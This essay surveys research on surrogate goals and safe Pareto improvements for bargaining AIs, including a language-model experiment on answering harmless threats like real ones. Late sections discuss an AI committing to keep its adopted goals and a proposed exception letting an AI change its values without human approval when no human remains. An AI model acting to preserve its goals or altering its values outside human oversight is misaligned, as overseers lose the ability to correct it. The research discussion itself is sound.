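A surrogate goal should not interfere with the agent's other goals. An agent that always hated platinum spheres might waste money inspecting jewellers' workshops. Baumann suggests choosing something that hardly ever comes up, or making the goal dormant until somebody makes a threat. With a dormant goal, the agent would mind a sphere only if someone had made it to carry out a threat.

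The agent must then tell threats from offers. Suppose a jeweller is already making a 42.82-centimetre sphere for a customer and offers to stop for a fee. This is an offer, and the agent should turn it down, since it has no reason to care about the customer's sphere. If it mistakes the offer for a threat, it pays for nothing and gives other people a reason to start making spheres. If it mistakes a threat for an offer, it ignores the sphere, and the threatener learns to threaten the agent's life instead. To avoid both mistakes, the agent has to judge correctly what would happen by default. Baumann thinks that training AI systems to recognise threats reliably may be a critical problem.

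Some harm can't be redirected. An AI that makes money from workers who suffer would not make the same money from a meaningless calculation, and a sadist would not enjoy running one.

The surrogate must also leave threateners no reason to threaten the original goal. If an agent who fears being killed chose "preventing murder" as its surrogate, a death threat would target both goals, so the surrogate should be unrelated to the original. Even then, a threatener who wants as much pressure as possible might threaten both. Baumann therefore suggests a surrogate with no upper limit, such as hating larger spheres more. If A wanted to make her threat ten times worse, she could then threaten a bigger sphere without adding damage to B's house.

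Surrogate goals must also be credible, because threateners act on what they believe about the target. If A thinks that B's new goal is a trick, she will threaten his house as before. B still cares about his house and will react as he always did, so Baumann concludes that he is no worse off than without the surrogate. But once B really hates the sphere, he has a reason to hide this, since telling people could attract threats to make one, so it is easier to announce the change before making it. AIs might be able to inspect or simulate each other closely enough to check whether a surrogate goal is real, and designers could build the surrogate into an AI from the start.

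In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that credibility conflicts with non-interference. People can see that an agent wants to live because it keeps avoiding danger, but they don't see it acting against spheres, because a good surrogate goal hardly affects its behaviour. The agent could spend some money opposing spheres to be believed, but that would be wasteful if it could show its goals more directly.

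Finally, a surrogate should make threats neither more nor less attractive to threateners. If A lost only 100 by making the object, her average gain would rise from 250 to 450, and threatening B would be worthwhile even if he gave in only one time in eleven, so she and others would make more threats. If adopting a surrogate left threateners worse off, they might punish agents who adopted one, as a warning to others. Baumann worries that they would aim this punishment at the original goal, because an agent that is still deciding whether to adopt a surrogate does not yet care about the surrogate.

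Neutrality is difficult to achieve. The platinum sphere would weigh nearly 900 kilograms and contain metal worth tens of millions of dollars, so murder might be cheaper. But death threats are illegal and better mining could make platinum cheap, either of which could make the sphere a more attractive threat. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate that becomes easier or harder to threaten whenever the original does. A meaningless calculation would do this when the price of computing power changes. But an AI that tortures minds also makes enemies, and one that runs a useless calculation probably doesn't, so some threateners who would never torture anyone might be willing to run the calculation. The target could compensate by taking only larger calculations seriously.

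Neutrality is even harder to achieve when several agents care about the same thing. Suppose that an agent's relatives also want her to live, and each of them adopts a different surrogate. A death threat puts pressure on the whole family, but a threat to make her sphere puts pressure only on her, so a threatener may prefer the death threat. If everyone adopts the same surrogate, a threat meant for one person also puts pressure on people who never cared about her. Baumann proposes that agents choose surrogates that are as similar to each other as their original goals are. He admits that they might struggle to coordinate, and that some might cheat by choosing a rare surrogate that few people would threaten.

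### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) formalizes a more general version of the idea. In its main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission it trusts. A commission can send an army to claim the desert or keep it at home to defend the country. If only one country claims the desert, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. If both do, they go to war and each gets −3. A country could also do without an army and send only its leader to make the claim, but an armed neighbour would then invade it.

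The countries can do better by giving their commissions new instructions. Neither commission may raise an army, and both must treat a clash between the two leaders as being as bad as a war. The commissions then face the same choice with the same payoffs, so they should make the same claims as before. But if both claim the desert, there is no war, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one, so neither country can take advantage of an unarmed neighbour.

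In one equilibrium of this game, each commission claims the desert one time in four, so they clash one time in sixteen. The new instructions then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know how often their commissions would clash, because the instructions never leave either country worse off.

This is a *safe Pareto improvement*, meaning that every original player is certain to do at least as well, by their own values, when the representatives follow the new instructions as when they play the original game. Oesterheld and Conitzer derive such improvements from two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that removing an option does not change how they play if another option is better whatever the other side does. The second is that they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of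 the payoffs.

Some safe Pareto improvements require only one player to change its instructions. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource. The first can steal from it, so the second controls access tightly, which slows both down. The first robot's owner forbids it to steal, but tells it to choose between projects as if it were still stealing under tight control. The second robot can now relax its controls, while the bargaining over which project to work on stays the same.

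A surrogate goal is also mainly a change by one side, though it helps only if the threatener responds to it. DiGiovanni notes that the target need not come to hate anything new, as long as it responds to a surrogate threat as it would to an ordinary one. He calls this *concession equivalence* and describes it with a cost ratio, α. A target's policy is α-concession-equivalent if it is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible ordinary threat that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. With α = 1.1, B would give in to a surrogate threat that would cost A 500 to carry out as often as to an ordinary threat that would cost her 550.

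If α is slightly above 1, A has a small reason to prefer the surrogate. She may need a larger reason if she isn't sure that B is sincere. Suppose she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that B is faking and would never give in to the surrogate threat. The surrogate threat would then work only 47.5 per cent of the time instead of 50. For her to gain as much from it as from an ordinary threat, its cost would have to fall to about 429, which means an α of about 1.17.

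Another option is to make the target slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats. However, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* that a threatener may be too incompetent to notice the surrogate. The target will then give in to ordinary threats less often for no benefit, and the threatener will do real harm more often.

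**Simulated conflict** is a second kind of safe Pareto improvement. Two AIs bargain as they otherwise would, but agree that if they fail to reach a deal, they will simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent, along with "counting coup", in which Plains Indian warriors won honour by touching an enemy without killing him. The simulation must not include soldiers or civilians detailed enough to feel pain, because it would then cause some of the suffering that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

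### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether AI agents based on language models could follow a surrogate goal, in this case preventing other people from burning their own money. They had GPT-4 draft scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand to produce a set of 101. In one scenario, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy an entry in its business directory. It threatens to spend a certain sum on spreading rumours about him in one version, and to burn the same sum in another. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

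The researchers asked a model what to do 20 times for each scenario and measured how often it gave in. They wanted it to give in to the burning of money exactly as often as it had given in to the ordinary threat before it had a surrogate goal. They compared four methods:

- **Simple prompting:** instructions that explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt this one.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training on examples in which the model answers surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
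- **A three-step method:** the model decides whether it faces a surrogate threat, rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and then answers the rewritten version.
- **The three-step method with fine-tuned rewriting:** the same steps, with extra training for the second.

In the three-step method, each step is a separate conversation, so when the model decides whether to give in, its prompt mentions only rumours about a restaurant and not the threat to burn money. If the prompt revealed that the actual threat was harmless, the model might refuse more often.

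Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, and the three-step method came a close second. Simple prompting did much worse with every model. The fine-tuned model trained on 69 scenarios and also did well on the other 32. It did better when trained on its own answers than when trained on answers from GPT-4, the stronger model. The results for the three-step method with GPT-3.5 are less reliable because that model often refused to rewrite the threats and gave usable answers for only 55 scenarios.

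To look for side effects, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 1,216 further cases in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, such as a bush fire near a house full of cash. A good surrogate goal should not change the models' choices in these cases. The three-step method changed them by at most 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9 per cent. Simple prompting changed them by a little over 5 per cent when the models could reason before answering, and by more than 10 per cent when they couldn't. Simple prompting also made Claude 3 Opus score much lower on some standard ability tests, apparently because it refused more questions, but did not affect GPT-4. The three-step method had little or no effect on these tests and the fewest side effects overall.

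The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and some hardly ever gave in to threats. That would have made the test trivial, so the researchers wrote a prompt that produced more varied behaviour. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones until the prompt told them not to. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that this comes from the models' training text, in which someone who writes "give me $100 or I'll bake nine very salty loaves" usually has a reason to think that the other person minds about the loaves.

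The experiment is good evidence that a simple program around a language model can make the model treat two kinds of threat alike. But it had no real threateners, so it did not test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate or choose to threaten it. The agents also had only two answers to choose from, whereas in a real dispute the restaurant owner could respond to rumours with an advertising campaign, and it is unclear what the matching response to burnt money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

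### Threateners with private information

A may know things about her costs that B doesn't. For example, she may already have someone willing to wreck B's house cheaply, and so prefer the ordinary threat even though B designed the surrogate to be slightly more attractive. B can make the surrogate even more attractive, but that encourages threats and weakens his position.

Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models this trade-off. Suppose A's costs for the two threats vary independently, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100, and threatening the surrogate costs *m* less on average. A threatens the surrogate if doing so turns out to cost less, which has probability Φ(*m*/(100√2)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Baumann calculates B's loss with Nash's bargaining model. If the threat is fully credible, B gives up half of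 whatever the surrogate saves A.

| Average saving for A, *m* | Chance that A threatens the surrogate | B's average loss in bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 28 |
| 100 | 76% | 60 |
| 200 | 92% | 103 |
| 300 | 98% | 150 |

With a real harm of 10,000, the surrogate in the third row is worth having if the chance that A carries out her threat is above about 1.1 per cent. Moving to the fourth row is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 8 per cent. If the threatened harm were a million, B would have good reason to make the surrogate very attractive. Private information is therefore a weaker objection in the cases that matter most for suffering risks, provided the target counts the suffering as a very large loss.

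### Whether the agent would keep its new goal

Yudkowsky independently thought of a similar idea but rejected it. He wanted to protect the world from an AI that ended up pursuing the exact opposite of its goals, for example because of a mistake in its code. If the AI ranked a universe full of some harmless object as the worst outcome, reversing its goals would lead it to make a great many of those objects instead of causing a great deal of suffering.

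His objection, as Baumann reports it, was that such an AI would not be *reflectively consistent*, meaning it would want to change its own goals. An agent that hates platinum spheres has the same reason to guard against threats about spheres as it once had to guard against threats of death. It might adopt a second surrogate to protect the first one, or delete the first one, and then people would go back to threatening its life.

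Baumann replies that the agent could commit itself to keeping its new goals, perhaps by valuing their preservation for its own sake. He concedes that nobody knows quite how to do this, and that making further changes impossible could be a mistake if the agent later discovered a good reason to change them again. An updateless agent might not have this problem, because if taking threats about spheres seriously is the best policy for its original goals, it will follow that policy without changing what it wants.

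This seems a good answer to the worry about consistency, but it applies only to updateless agents. An ordinary agent has to solve the commitment problem before it adopts the surrogate, because afterwards it will judge the matter by its new goals.

Stuart Armstrong proposed a different protection against an AI that pursues the opposite of its intended goals. Its designers would choose two excellent outcomes and give the AI a score of 1 for the first, −1 for the second and 0 for everything else. Whether the AI maximises or minimises its score, the result should be excellent. But it would be indifferent between all other outcomes, including torture and an ordinary good life. The protection therefore depends heavily on the AI being able to reach one of the two chosen outcomes.

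Baumann also considers a surrogate goal whose violation would be good. A target who cares about digital minds could give its AI a dormant goal of preventing a threatener from running a million happy minds. Carrying out this threat would take about as many resources as carrying out a threat of torture, but it would create a million good lives. Baumann calls this variant particularly brittle. One problem is that the AI's designer would be pleased whenever the AI refused to give in.

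### The temptation to bargain harder

Ordinary surrogate goals create a milder form of the same temptation. If the worst A will do is make a harmless object, B loses nothing when his AI refuses and 400 when it gives in, so he would like an AI that always refuses. But if A expects him to choose such an AI, the surrogate threat is useless to her and she will go back to threatening his house.

Vojta Kovařík regards this as the main weakness of surrogate goals. In his example, a merchant gets 3 if his caravan gives in to armed bandits and −2 if it resists, so it gives in. If the caravan promises to treat toy guns exactly like real ones and the bandits switch to toys, the merchant gets 4 if it gives in and 9 if it resists. Once more than half of the bandits carry toy guns, merchants do better with caravans that always resist, so bandits who foresee this will keep their real guns.

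No merchant has to plan this. If some caravans happen to be more stubborn than others, they will make more money and merchants will copy them. Kovařík expects the same of companies and governments that send out AIs to bargain for them. He concludes that surrogate goals will fail in more settings than one might expect, not that they are useless.

Oesterheld agreed that it would be a problem if people spent years making decisions about their AIs knowing that surrogate goals would protect them. But he thought some cases were easier. An agent that changes its own goals immediately will make all its later decisions with the new goals, so it won't want to refuse threats more often. Two people in a dispute could hire lawyers and pay them as if the harmless outcome were a real loss. The lawyers would then bargain as hard as they would in a real conflict, even if their clients begged them never to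 give in. Clients might still hire more aggressive lawyers than they otherwise would, although this is harder for someone who always uses the same lawyer.

Another researcher replied to Kovařík that the caravan should make a stronger promise: to resist only as often as it would have if toy guns had never been an option. Kovařík agreed that this would solve the problem, but he had no idea how a merchant could make such a promise. History would have gone differently without toy guns, and it might not be clear what the merchant would have done.

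Oesterheld himself has pointed out a related gap, which DiGiovanni calls the "justification gap", in the case for safe Pareto improvements. A safe Pareto improvement is better for everyone than a particular default, but one side may like a third option even more. The two countries are better off sending leaders than leaving their commissions to decide about armies, but that doesn't show that either should agree to it. One might do better still by publicly ordering its commission to claim the desert with an army whatever happens, in the hope that the other will back down.

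### When agents would agree

One way to close the gap is to find a change that improves on every strategy the agents might have chosen, not just one default. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that bargain through programs that can read each other's code. It uses *renegotiation*, in which a program first makes the demands it would have made anyway. If the demands clash and the other program also renegotiates, each proposes outcomes better for both than the conflict, and they accept one if their proposals match.

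DiGiovanni gives the example of two AIs negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands half of the influence whatever happens. The other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Because these demands are incompatible, the device goes off unless the AIs renegotiate. If they do, they still make the same demands but then agree to fight for control without the device, which both prefer to the device going off.

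DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain conditions on what the agents believe about each other, every agent prefers to use renegotiation. Under similar conditions, each is willing to renegotiate at least to the point where it gets its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. They also prove that renegotiation guarantees nothing beyond this.

For the two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60 units out of 100, the worst efficient outcome is to get 0 while the other gets everything. So each is sure of at least 0, instead of the −100 that a fight would bring. Likewise, an AI whose rival would otherwise torture minds the AI cares about would do no worse than if it had given in completely. That outcome could still be very bad if the rival wanted power to cause suffering later, but it avoids the torture that failed bargaining would cause.

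An agent loses little by offering such a fallback, because the other side gets no more from it by being stubborn than it could have had by conceding everything. The agents also don't have to agree in advance on a single improvement, since each can propose a range of them.

The result depends on several assumptions, and DiGiovanni and others at the Center on Long-Term Risk spent part of 2026 examining them:

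- **Independent commitments.** The agents choose their programs without influencing each other's choices. In unpublished work, the researchers found that the main argument doesn't seem to need this, but they have still to check what happens when one agent commits first and announces it.
- **No punishment for taking part.** An agent must not expect others to bargain harder against it because it renegotiates. The argument for this is that it can withdraw the fallback from anyone who does, which would defeat their purpose. But an aggressive agent might look only at whether its opponent renegotiates at all and ignore such details. One of the programs in the 2024 paper also offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. DiGiovanni thinks this is easy to repair but has not confirmed it formally.
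- **Checking what would have happened.** Each agent must be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs. Surrogate goals might be easier to check, because the other side may only need to confirm that the AI has the goal and makes all the decisions.

In the 2026 work, DiGiovanni also tries to define exactly what it means not to bargain harder, and distinguishes two conditions. Under *participation independence*, an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side hadn't taken part in the safe Pareto improvement. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it makes the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. An AI that demands 60 per cent from everyone satisfies participation independence. But if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known that its rival would refuse, it violates foreknowledge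 independence. It raised its demand because it expected the safe Pareto improvement to make conflict less harmful, and it may now get into a real fight with a rival that won't take part.

Participation independence and the assumptions about beliefs are together enough for the 2024 result. Agents may also need foreknowledge independence, but this is unsettled. Of the conditions, foreknowledge independence comes closest to answering Kovařík. It also seems safer to aim for, because threateners who have never heard of surrogate goals would then face the same target as before.

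Agents might not agree to an arrangement even if all of them would gain from it. A 2026 analysis listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page describes three obstacles and when agents can overcome each one. Taking part may encourage higher demands, an agent may refuse to take part in order to look aggressive, and agents may insist on different improvements. Disagreement over which improvement to adopt brings back the original bargaining problem, though usually with less at stake.

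Timing may matter as well. If B first makes his AI refuse most threats and then gives it a surrogate goal, he decides how stubborn it should be without having to care about the surrogate. An AI that has the surrogate goal from the start cares about the surrogate when it chooses its own bargaining policy. Oesterheld therefore thinks an agent should adopt a surrogate goal before it makes other commitments. Baumann adds that if an agent adopts the surrogate goal before a policy of refusal, any punishment for refusing would fall on the surrogate.

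Developers could rule out surrogate goals by accident. DiGiovanni imagines a company that, for good safety reasons, forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, however useful it would be in later conflicts. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human is left to ask. This exception would be risky, since an AI might misjudge whether the change it wanted was a surrogate goal. He also plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones. *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals*, from 2026, estimates that the total effort on safe Pareto improvements equals only about two and a half full-time jobs.
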